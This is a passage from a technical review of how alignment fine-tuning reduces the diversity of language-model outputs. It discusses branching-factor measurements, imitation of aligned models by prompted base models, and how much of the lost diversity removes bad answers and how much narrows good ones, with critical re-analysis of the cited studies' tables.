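A measure called the branching factor captures the spread that ranks miss. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of whole responses and N is their length in tokens. It is the effective number of next tokens at an average step. If a model always had four equally likely next tokens, B would be 4, and if it had no choice at all, B would be 1. The effective number of responses is B multiplied by itself N times, so small differences add up quickly. If alignment halves B, the effective number of 100-token responses shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰.

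Yang and colleagues estimated B from 50 responses per prompt, sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For short responses, they computed the entropy exactly at each step. For long ones, they averaged −log p over the sampled tokens, which approaches the same value as the text gets longer. Fifty samples miss some rare continuations, so the estimates are lower bounds, but ratios between a base model and its aligned version should be more reliable.

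In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, alignment typically cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. The cut was largest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. At those values, there are about 249,000 effective five-token openings before alignment and 2.5 after. Alignment had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

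The branching factor also tends to fall as a response goes on, in both base and aligned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model produced more text. The decline therefore seems to come mostly from the model conditioning on its own output, while alignment sets the level and makes the early decline steeper.

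These tests also show that adding context can widen the output. More words from a news article usually lowered the branching factor, but a longer list of forbidden words raised it. Yang and colleagues suggest that negative constraints are harder for a model to process. What a prompt suppresses depends on which continuations it makes probable, and a list of things to avoid may not make any particular continuation probable.

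The effect of each fine-tuning stage varied between models. On story prompts, SFT lowered the branching factor of the smaller OLMo 2 model by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the larger model, DPO lowered it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. In a third set of models, SFT reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, then reduced it to 2.17.

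Like the other diversity measures, the branching factor doesn't distinguish junk from good answers. It also ignores meaning. Two synonyms with the same continuation would double the number of choices at that step without adding an idea, and a 1% chance of a completely different answer would barely change the branching factor.

### Nudging a base model

Yang and colleagues suspect that alignment mainly makes a model open its responses with words such as "Sure", after which the base model's predictions are already narrow. They tested this with nudging, a method Fei and colleagues introduced in 2024. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 writes most of the response. Whenever its most probable next token has a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplies one word, then the base model continues.

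Most of these words came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly after them. The drop was slower on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The helper is small, so the effect is less likely to come from superior knowledge. Yang and colleagues conclude that a few stylistic tokens are enough to bring a base model close to the narrow distribution of an aligned one.

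However, part of the drop might occur with any helper, because the method inserts words where the base model is uncertain, and the branching factor falls over the course of a response anyway. The inserted word may also determine the content, as "Yes" or "No" would. A comparison that inserts the base model's own most probable word at the same positions would show how much of the effect depends on assistant-like style. Nudging still relies on fine-tuning, since the helper is an aligned model.

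### Imitating one aligned model

Lake and colleagues set prompting a harder test. They asked whether a base model could reproduce the responses of a particular aligned model, which they call the teacher. This matters for the question of suppression because a prompt that fully reproduced the teacher's distribution would suppress everything the teacher does. They tried six prompts, each with three examples:

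- The original URIAL prompt, with answers written by people.
- The same questions with the teacher's answers.
- Random questions from the test collection, again with the teacher's answers.
- The questions most similar to the new one, with the teacher's answers.
- Questions whose teacher answers most resemble the teacher's answer to the new question.
- The URIAL questions with the teacher's answers, each preceded by a summary that GPT-4 wrote. The prompt ends with the new question and a summary of the teacher's answer to it.

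For each question, Lake and colleagues drew five responses from the prompted base model, measured each one's word overlap with a single response from the aligned model, and used the highest overlap as their main score. They compared this with the average similarity between the aligned model's own responses. With summaries in the prompt, Llama 2 scored 0.33 on LIMA-OE and 0.31 on ConflictingQA, while Llama 2 Chat's similarity to itself was 0.34 and 0.36. They conclude that the base model can get about as close to the aligned model as the aligned model's responses are to each other.

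That comparison favours the prompted model, since it sets the best of five against an average. Lake and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that a prompted base model will naturally vary more, and that they only want to know whether some of its samples come close. This is a fair test of what the base model can do. Suppression is about how often it does it, so the average is the better measure here. The fuller results for ConflictingQA include both:

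| Llama 2 version | Helpfulness | Words | Self-similarity | Best overlap with teacher | Average overlap with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, question only | 2.21 | 35 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| URIAL, human answers | 4.00 | 203 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| URIAL, teacher's answers | 4.29 | 272 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Similar questions | 4.41 | 320 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Summaries | 4.38 | 314 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
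| Llama 2 Chat | 4.78 | 412 | 0.36 | – | 0.36 |

On average, the best prompt reaches 0.25 rather than 0.31. It closes about two-thirds of the gap between the bare question and the teacher's self-similarity, which is impressive for a change of prompt but well short of a match. If the chat model's overlaps with itself vary as much as the prompted model's, its best of five would be around 0.42.

Mistral Instruct, another aligned model, had no examples from Llama 2 Chat, yet its responses have an average overlap of 0.21 with Llama 2 Chat's. The original URIAL prompt reaches 0.20. Much of the similarity therefore seems to be what any two assistants share when they answer the same question, and examples from Llama 2 Chat add only a few hundredths to the overlap.

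The summaries create a second problem, because they contain much of the answer. The summary in the renewable energy example names nearly all the energy sources that the full answer describes. A base model given such a summary has to expand it in the right style, but it doesn't have to select the content. Without summaries, the best overlap on ConflictingQA falls to 0.27, whether the examples are chosen at random, for similar questions or for similar answers.

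Word overlap is a crude measure of imitation, so Lake and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how well the responses from their best prompt matched the teacher's. A score of 1 meant that the content matched, and 2 meant that the format did too. The average over 30 questions was 1.73 for LIMA-OE and 1.40 for ConflictingQA. These ratings suggest that the imitations are closer in content than the word overlaps imply, but the summaries already contained most of that content.

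Compared with the original URIAL prompt, prompts with examples from similar questions score 0.41 points higher on helpfulness and only 0.01 higher on self-similarity. Prompting can evidently control quality somewhat further with almost no loss of the variety that self-similarity measures. These prompts still depend on fine-tuning, since the teacher wrote the examples.

### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

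Lake et al., Lin et al. and Yang et al. all connect their results to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities before alignment, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Zhou et al. proposed the hypothesis in 2023 after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and getting a capable assistant.

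The hypothesis predicts that the right prompt should bring out most of an aligned model's behaviour from a base model. URIAL's ratings support this for ordinary questions, as does the finding that most shifted tokens occur in stylistic phrases. The imitation experiment also shows that a base model can write up given content much as its aligned version would. Lake and colleagues consider an ability that a prompt can reliably bring out to be one the model already has.

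The evidence is weaker for tasks that require more than a suitable format. Lin and colleagues write that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL with several base models, including the base version of GPT-4, on MT-Bench, an instruction-following benchmark. URIAL gave reasonable results but lagged behind fine-tuned models.

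*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest. When the base model received only that part, it did well enough on safety and on avoiding toxic language, but it fell short of the aligned model on school mathematics and TruthfulQA. The KL divergence between the two models also stayed above zero, so their output distributions still differed.

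Fine-tuning can also make a model's knowledge worse. When asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, the Mistral base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name, Meta, while Mistral Instruct answered that it had not changed. Lin and colleagues interpret this as forgetting during SFT. One example can't show how common the problem is, but it doesn't fit the view that alignment changes only style.

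Some of the dispute is about words. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed definition, so critics and defenders can mean different things by them. It proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance with the model's help. In its tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, post-training made the required programs much shorter. On this view, a base model may already contain an ability that takes a lot of information to bring out, and alignment makes it easy to reach. A rough parallel is a base model that needs a thousand-token prompt to answer helpfully when an aligned model needs only the question.

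On ConflictingQA, the Llama 2 chat model's answers are less varied than those of the prompted Llama 2 versions, with a self-similarity of 0.36 compared with 0.23 to 0.26. Length probably isn't the main reason, because self-similarity barely changed as the prompted answers grew from 203 to 320 words. If alignment only selected the assistant-like part of the base distribution, a prompt that selected the same part should leave about the same variety. The prompts may therefore select a broader set of responses than alignment does, or alignment may also narrow the set it selects.

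### How strongly each method suppresses bad continuations

The difference between prompting and fine-tuning is clearest when sampling settings don't narrow the output distribution. Yang and colleagues tested base and aligned models on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with five worked examples in each prompt. They first sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p cut-off of 0.9, then at a temperature of 1.0 with no cut-off.

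| Model | Accuracy, restricted sampling | Accuracy, unrestricted sampling | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B, aligned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |

With restricted sampling, the large base model is as accurate as its aligned version. Without the restrictions, it loses far more accuracy than the aligned version. The examples in the prompt had evidently left many bad continuations with a small probability, and the sampling settings had been removing them. The small aligned model also loses a fifth of its accuracy without the restrictions, so fine-tuning doesn't always suppress these continuations well either.

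A small chance of error at each token adds up over a long response. If each token has a 0.1% chance of sending the response off course, about 26% of 300-token responses will go wrong. If the chance is 0.01%, about 3% will. A prompt can therefore make nearly every token look right and still leave a noticeable share of bad responses.

The branching factor does not always reflect this difference. Under restricted sampling on the same kind of questions, it was 1.31 for the large base model and 1.28 for the aligned one, a much smaller gap than the factor of 2 to 5 in the main experiments. The accuracy of single sampled answers still varied more for the base model, with a standard deviation of 27.8 compared with 16.4 for the aligned model.

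Suppression from fine-tuning also seems to recover faster from disruption. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a response with random tokens, the branching factor rose in both kinds of model, but the aligned models returned to a narrow distribution sooner.

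## How much of the lost diversity is the removal of bad responses

Researchers can find how much of a measured loss of diversity comes from removing bad responses by comparing diversity among all outputs with diversity among only those that pass a quality test. The answer depends on what the test checks and how many outputs pass.

### Counting only usable programs

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) define "effective semantic diversity" as the variety among outputs that meet a quality threshold. They measured it mainly on computer programs, because programs can be evaluated by running them, without a model to judge them.

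They took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the goal from each. The prompt describes the input, gives an example and names the function to write, but the model decides what the function does. In one task, the model chooses what to compute from up to 30 rows of four numbers. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input, and two valid programs have the same behaviour if their outputs match on all the inputs. The simplest diversity score is the number of distinct behaviours among the valid programs, divided by 32. A model with 20 valid programs and 8 distinct behaviours would score 0.25.

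This threshold removes broken programs but is low enough to let pointless ones through. For example, a program that returns its first input unchanged is valid, and one that adds 1 to another program's result counts as different from that program.

Shypula and colleagues compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, using three prompts for each. They report differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.8 already counts as large. The table compares SFT models first with models that also went through reinforcement learning, then with all preference-tuned models (DPO and reinforcement learning together):

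| Measure | SFT to reinforcement learning | SFT to all preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | +3.19 | +0.97 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +2.49 | +0.77 |
| Semantic diversity, valid programs only | −3.12 | −1.31 |
| Syntactic diversity, all programs | −2.43 | −1.30 |
| Embedding distance, all programs | −2.29 | −1.86 |

Preference-tuned models write more valid programs than SFT models, but a smaller share of those programs are distinct. For example, if an SFT model writes 10 valid programs with 8 distinct behaviours and a preference-tuned model writes 20 with 12, the proportion of distinct behaviours falls from 80% to 60%, but the user gets 12 different working programs instead of 8. Measures that ignore validity don't capture this gain. The gain is clearest for reinforcement learning, since the difference between SFT and DPO alone was not statistically significant.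 Models with every kind of fine-tuning had higher effective diversity than the base models.

The result also depends on the number of samples. For example, a base model might have 100 possible behaviours and write valid programs 10% of the time, while an aligned model has 20 behaviours and writes valid programs 90% of the time. In 32 samples, the base model gives about three valid programs, so the aligned model offers more choice. In 10,000 samples, the base model could show nearly all of its 100 behaviours, while the aligned model would still have 20. Effective semantic diversity measures what a user gets from a modest number of attempts, not how many good responses the model can still produce.

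### What a mixed pair contributes

The count is hard to compare across models when it covers only valid programs, because models produce different numbers of them and the proportion of distinct behaviours tends to fall as that number grows. Shypula and colleagues therefore also define a pairwise version, which averages a distance over all pairs of programs. The distance is 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and behave alike, and 1 otherwise.

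"Otherwise" includes a valid program paired with a broken one. The table shows the effect on ten programs, which form 45 pairs:

| Ten programs | Distinct valid behaviours | Score as printed | Score if only valid pairs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 valid and all alike, 5 broken | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 10 valid, in two groups of 5 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 valid, in groups of 8 and 2 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
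| 10 valid and all alike | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The printed rule gives the same score to a model that fails half the time and otherwise writes the same program every time as to a model that never fails and writes two different programs. The score also rises as the share of valid programs grows to half, even if the valid programs are all the same. In that case, going from 10% to 50% valid would raise the score from about 0.18 to 0.50.

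The effect on the published results depends on where Shypula and colleagues used the rule. In their appendix, they describe the count as sufficient for most of their experiments, which always draw 32 samples, and the pairwise version as necessary for the comparison restricted to valid programs. That comparison contains no mixed pairs, so the finding that valid programs become more repetitive holds under either rule. If they also used the printed rule for the main comparison, part of the reported rise in effective diversity would only reflect higher validity. The main text doesn't make clear whether they did.

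### Stories rated by a judge model

For 100 creative writing prompts, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both on scales that run from 0 to 1 after conversion. The distance between two stories is then

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

This formula avoids the problem with mixed pairs, because a worthless story contributes nothing to any pair. It also grades quality on a scale instead of using a pass mark, so two excellent stories that differ slightly can score the same as two mediocre ones that differ a lot.

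They report that preference tuning raised this quality-weighted diversity well above the SFT level, with d = 1.54, and that reinforcement learning did so with d = 2.76. The raw scores in their appendix do not show such a rise. For the smaller Llama 3.1, the averages over the three prompts, out of 100, are:

| Version | Quality | Dissimilarity, ignoring quality | Quality-weighted diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
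| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

SFT doubles the base model's weighted score. After that, quality rises by half and dissimilarity falls by half, and the two changes roughly cancel. In nine raw-score comparisons between an SFT model and a reinforcement-learning version of it, the weighted score fell in five, from 19.4 to 18.7 on average. The significance tests and the raw scores may come from different runs. Until someone reconciles them, the stories are evidence that fine-tuning gives a user more good variety than a base model does, but not that preference tuning adds more than SFT.

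Not every tuned model outscored the base model. Meta's own Instruct version of the same model averaged only 4.0, less than half the base model's score, because the judge rated its stories even lower for quality. This is surprising for a finished assistant, and the prompts may not have suited it.

### Splitting the loss on six checkable tasks

Karouzos and colleagues apply the same idea to Olmo 3, whose training lines produce the Think and Instruct models. Six of their 15 tasks have answers that a program can check: three sets of mathematics problems, two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP) and the instruction-following test IFEval. For each prompt, they compute the mean embedding distance among all 16 outputs, then among only the correct ones if there are at least two. The part of the fall in diversity that persists among correct outputs is narrowing, and the rest is quality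 control, meaning the removal of incorrect outputs.

In the invented example with 14 responses, the filter leaves the distance among useful answers at 0.28, so all of the lost diversity comes from removing bad responses. The tilt at b = 0.1 lowers the overall distance from 0.65 to 0.16 and the distance among useful answers from 0.28 to 0.16. The fall among useful answers is 0.12, about a quarter of the overall fall of 0.49, and the other three-quarters comes from removing bad responses.

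On the real tasks, Karouzos and colleagues report that 83.4% of the diversity loss persists on IFEval, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. They conclude that the loss is partly harmful collapse, as some argue, and partly quality control, as Lake and colleagues argue, in proportions that depend on the task.

Their table of distances gives somewhat different shares. For the final Instruct model, dividing the fall among correct outputs by the fall among all outputs gives:

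| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share that persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

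Except for MBPP, the differences are modest and could come from averaging over different models. For MBPP, the table implies that 62% of the loss persists for Instruct and 65% for Think, so the published 38% looks like the share due to quality control rather than the share that persists. If so, MBPP belongs with mathematics, and HumanEval is the only one of the six tasks where quality control explains most of the loss.

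IFEval is at the other end of the range partly because its test checks only explicit constraints, so an off-topic response of the right length passes. The base model's correct outputs are almost as varied as all its outputs (0.333 against 0.349), which suggests the test removes little of the irrelevant text. When a weak quality test leaves irrelevant responses among the "correct" outputs, their later disappearance counts as a loss of diversity among correct outputs.

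### Few correct answers, on easier problems

HumanEval has the opposite problem, since the base model hardly ever passes. It solves 1.6% of the 164 problems on a single attempt and 23 of them (14.0%) at least once in 16 attempts, which makes about 42 correct programs in total. The measure needs two correct programs per problem, so the base model's figure of 0.123 comes from at most about 20 problems. The Instruct model solves 98.2% of the problems at least once, and its figure of 0.091 comes from nearly all of them.

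Even the number of correct programs is uncertain. Karouzos and colleagues list the base model's accuracy on HumanEval as 18% next to the filtered distances, but the share of problems solved at least once is 14.0%. Average accuracy cannot exceed that share, so the two figures must come from different ways of scoring the same benchmark.

The problems a weak model solves are usually easy ones, which probably have fewer distinct solutions. This would make the base model's correct outputs look less varied than they would on the full set, hiding some of the narrowing. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because a base model may solve a problem and then add unrelated text, and a check of the final answer may still pass the output. The extra text increases the distance between correct outputs without adding a useful idea.

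A fair comparison would use the same problems for both models and the same number of correct outputs per problem. On HumanEval this would require many samples, because a base model with a success rate of 1.6% needs about 125 attempts to produce two correct programs, and far more on a hard problem.

GSM8K allows a better comparison because the base model gets about 8.5 of its 16 answers per problem right. Karouzos and colleagues put the effective number of distinct meanings among correct answers (the Vendi score) at 1.7 for the base model and 1.3 for Think, which gets about 15 right. Think scored lower even though its larger number of correct answers gave the Vendi score more room to rise. Some narrowing among correct answers is therefore likely, though the base model had little of this variety to lose.

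Measures designed for code make the HumanEval result look less reassuring. A general text embedding may place two solutions to the same problem close together just because they share a function name and a purpose. So Karouzos and colleagues also compare syntax trees, which represent a program as nested parts such as loops, conditions and function calls. They list each program's small subtrees and compute one minus the share of subtrees that two programs have in common. Two solutions can have similar names and comments but very different trees if one uses a loop and the other calls itself.

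Among correct programs, this distance is 0.53 for Think on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the contrast as structural narrowing. The two figures come from different benchmarks, so their difference does not measure the loss, but 0.89 is high for correct programs. Alignment may well have reduced the structural variety of working code in a way that the text embedding missed.

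Shypula and colleagues found a different pattern on open-ended tasks. Among valid programs, those from preference-tuned models had fewer distinct behaviours than those from SFT models, but their syntax was not significantly less diverse. Behaviour could vary because the tasks had no goal, whereas correct HumanEval programs can differ only in how they are written. The baselines also differ, since Shypula and colleagues compared preference-tuned models with SFT models, while the HumanEval study compared final models with a base model.

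### Voting among sixteen answers

Majority voting makes use of variety by having the model answer a question 16 times and choosing the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, voting raises the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raises Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to the lack of variety among its correct answers, which means that further samples provide no independent evidence.

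Voting helps Think less than the base model partly because Think can gain at most 7 points, while the base model can gain 44. But voting also corrects a smaller share of Think's errors, about 6% compared with about 55% for the base model. When Think is wrong, it tends to be wrong in the same way across samples.

That consistency matters more for wrong answers than for correct ones, because all correct answers to a GSM8K problem give the same number, and different ways of reaching it do not change the vote. Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from each other. If 7 of 16 answers are correct, the correct answer wins when the other 9 are all different but loses when they agree on one wrong number. The variety that makes voting work for the base model is therefore largely the variety that quality control removes. Voting also removes it, but requires generating 16 answers instead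 of one. Even after voting, the base model is 13 points less accurate than a single answer from Think.

The comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra problems, Think with its reasoning switched off and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics are both right about 49% of the time. Voting adds 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers are about twice as far apart. Karouzos and colleagues take this as evidence that variety among correct answers determines the benefit of repeated sampling. But the distance among all answers also more than doubles, from 0.064 to 0.144, so scattered errors could explain the larger gain just as well.

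When a program can check every attempt, one correct attempt is enough. On HumanEval, Think solves 87.7% of problems in one attempt and 95.7% in 16, while Instruct solves 81.2% and 98.2%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this reversal to a more collapsed distribution in Think, but by their embedding measure, Think's outputs are more varied (0.117 against 0.093 for Instruct). Embedding distance evidently does not capture the variety that matters for finding a working program.

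On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowers accuracy slightly, from 10.0% to 8.6% for the base model and from 8.6% to 6.9% for Think. When a model's most common answer is the misconception, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to select it.

### One answer to a factual question

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a larger loss of diversity on TruthfulQA. Liu sampled ten responses to each question at a temperature of 1.0 and grouped them into clusters meant to correspond to meanings. All ten responses fell into one cluster for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and for 28.5% with the aligned version. Liu summarises the change as a 2.6-fold reduction in diversity.

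The size of the effect depends on the training recipe, and Qwen3-14B is an extreme case. The same rate was 5.5% for an aligned Llama model with three billion parameters and 1.0% for an aligned Mistral model. In a series of models trained from a Mistral base, it rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and to 4.0% after DPO, but it was only 0.5% for the Tulu 3 version of Llama 3.1, which also went through DPO.

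The clusters also depend on wording. Liu's main method groups responses that share enough pairs of adjacent words, so, like word-overlap self-similarity, it can misjudge meaning. "The seeds will pass through your body" and "The seeds will not pass through your body" share five of their eight distinct word pairs but contradict each other. A base model that phrases one answer in ten ways, or adds different irrelevant text each time, will appear to give ten different answers. An aligned model that starts every response with the same stock phrase will appear more uniform than it is. The gap between 1.0% and 28.5% therefore reflects changes in both style and meaning.

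Liu also clustered the responses with embeddings, which depend less on exact wording. Across 790 questions, the aligned model's responses formed a single cluster 40% of the time when compared by word pairs and 79% of the time when compared by embeddings. This shows that the main method does not exaggerate how often the aligned model's responses group together, but it doesn't show that each group has a single meaning. At the same similarity threshold, two embedding models gave rates of 78% and 92%, and embeddings can also place a statement close to its denial. It would be more useful here to know how much the base model's rate rises under the same embeddings, because that would show how much of its apparent variety was wording.

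The clustering also doesn't test the quality of responses. Suppose a base model gives the right answer and six misconceptions. If alignment leaves only the right answer, the fall from seven clusters to one comes entirely from removing wrong answers, but if it leaves only a misconception, the same fall is harmful. Many TruthfulQA questions have one correct answer, so a single cluster may be what a user wants. Counting clusters among correct responses would distinguish these cases.

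The result matters more for detecting errors. A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to sample several answers and see how much they disagree. When all ten answers fall into one cluster, the estimate is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Liu measures error detection by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On single-cluster questions, this probability is 0.5 by construction. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities does slightly better on the same questions, at 0.603, because a model can spread probability over different words even when it always reaches the same answer.

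On GSM8K, token entropy is more useful and reaches 0.724. Answering only the half of the problems with the lowest uncertainty raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Removing wrong answers can thus make a model more reliable while making its remaining errors harder to spot through disagreement. This drawback exists even if none of the removed answers was worth keeping.

### Where there is no test

Variety is most valuable for stories, advice and contested questions, which have no answer that a program can check. A judge model can score their quality, as in Lake and colleagues' coverage test, but its scores may reflect the same preferences that narrowed the outputs. For these tasks, Karouzos and colleagues report only the overall loss of diversity. On story prompts, the mean distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time. On PRISM,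 a set of conversations about contested values, the distance fell from 0.408 to 0.091.

Those figures still allow a rough bound. If alignment only removed unacceptable stories, the base model's acceptable stories were already as close together as Think's, at an average distance of about 0.20, and the base model's higher average of 0.54 must come from pairs that include an unacceptable story. If those pairs are completely unrelated, with a distance of 1, at least 24% of the base model's stories must have been unacceptable. The same calculation for PRISM gives 19%. If those pairs are typically only 0.8 apart, because both texts respond to the same prompt, the shares rise to 34% and 26%.

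A base model could plausibly fail that often, so quality control alone might explain even these large drops. The judge's preferences do not show whether it does, because a story can lose to a better one and still be acceptable. Human readers could partly test this explanation by counting the unacceptable responses in a sample of a few hundred from the base model. If the share of unacceptable responses is below the bound, alignment must also have narrowed the acceptable ones. Otherwise, both explanations remain possible.

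## Why acceptable responses are lost as well

For stories and advice, it is hard to tell whether alignment reduces the variety of acceptable responses or only removes bad ones. Requests for a random choice avoid this problem because all valid answers are equally good. For example, a model that nearly always gives 7 when asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 has not improved its answers by dropping the other numbers.

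### Random numbers and guessing games

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) made this request to the base version of Llama 3.1 and to four aligned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One aligned version was Meta's Instruct model. The other three were trained with Tulu 3, an open training recipe, and were taken after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. West and Potts discarded the few outputs that broke the instructions and kept sampling until they had 1,500 valid numbers per model, so they compared only acceptable responses.

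The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, although 7 was already the most common. The aligned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's Instruct model gave it most of the time. West and Potts measured unevenness with the chi-square statistic, which divides the squared gap between each number's observed and expected counts by the expected count, then sums the results. The aligned models scored roughly ten times as high as the base models, or more, and the SFT version came closest to the base. The 70-billion-parameter versions, including the base model, spread their answers less evenly than the small ones.

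Lower entropy alone does not explain the gap. West and Potts raised the temperature of the small aligned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The aligned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, apparently because much of the added randomness went into invalid outputs.

When the models had to write ten numbers in a row, the totals for each number became much more even. At 70 billion parameters, the three Tulu versions had chi-square values of 18 to 23, compared with 29 for the base model and an average of about 10 for a random source. But the aligned models achieved this largely by avoiding repeats, as people do when they make up random sequences, and the totals don't reveal this predictable pattern. Ten random draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats, and they contain none only about once in 650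 tries. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every aligned model most often produced none.

In some games, being predictable means losing. West and Potts had each model play rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and countered the likeliest one. In a version of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, the program searched the likeliest place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

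| Llama 3.1 version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

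The base models did not play rock-paper-scissors randomly either, since their most likely move typically had a probability near 0.5 instead of one third. But the aligned models were far easier to beat. They also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which was not consistently true of the base models.

Newer models still strongly favour particular answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the results of sending a model 200 requests in each of several formats. The model picked 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10, 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 about half the time. Five other model families concentrated on 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found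 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly answered Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 10 of 11 models failed on all 15 probability distributions tested when each request was independent. Without base models for comparison, these results can't show how much of this concentration alignment caused.

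Models can still produce the missing answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked the small Llama 3.1 Instruct model to name a random US state and, at each step, sampled only from the k top-ranked tokens, where k was the number of valid tokens. With a suitable temperature, this gave all the states nearly equal chances and produced no invalid answers. The model had ranked the valid continuations above the invalid ones but had given most of the probability to a few of the valid ones.

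A model that always picks 7 when asked for a random number does harm when people treat many of its outputs as a fair sample, but not when someone needs only one number. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that models asked to write multiple-choice questions put the correct answers in some positions too often, and that models asked to generate people in specified demographic proportions did not match those proportions.

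### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference training narrows the range of acceptable responses when the reward scores some of them above others. The scores may differ because people like familiar text. According to a summary by Skobelev and colleagues, *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that annotators tend to favour responses to which base models assign higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct.

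A simple formula for the reward shows what this preference would do:

R(y) = r(y) + a log p₀(y)

Here r(y) is the response's real quality, p₀(y) is its probability under the base model, and a is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Putting this reward into the exponential tilt gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp([r(y) + a log p₀(y)] / b) = p₀(y)^(1 + a/b) exp(r(y)/b)

For two responses of equal quality, the last factor cancels, and training raises the odds between them to the power 1 + a/b. If a = b, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. If a = 3b, they become 256 to 1. A mild preference for familiar responses can therefore have a large effect when the penalty for moving away from the base distribution is weak.

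Suppose the four useful answers in the invented example are equally good and a = b. Their probabilities after filtering, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, would become about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and the effective number of answers would fall from 3.6 to 2.9. The same mechanism could turn a slight preference for the number 7 into a strong one. If a base model picks 7 with probability 15% and each of the other ten numbers with probability 8.5%, raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them increases the probability of 7 to 49%.

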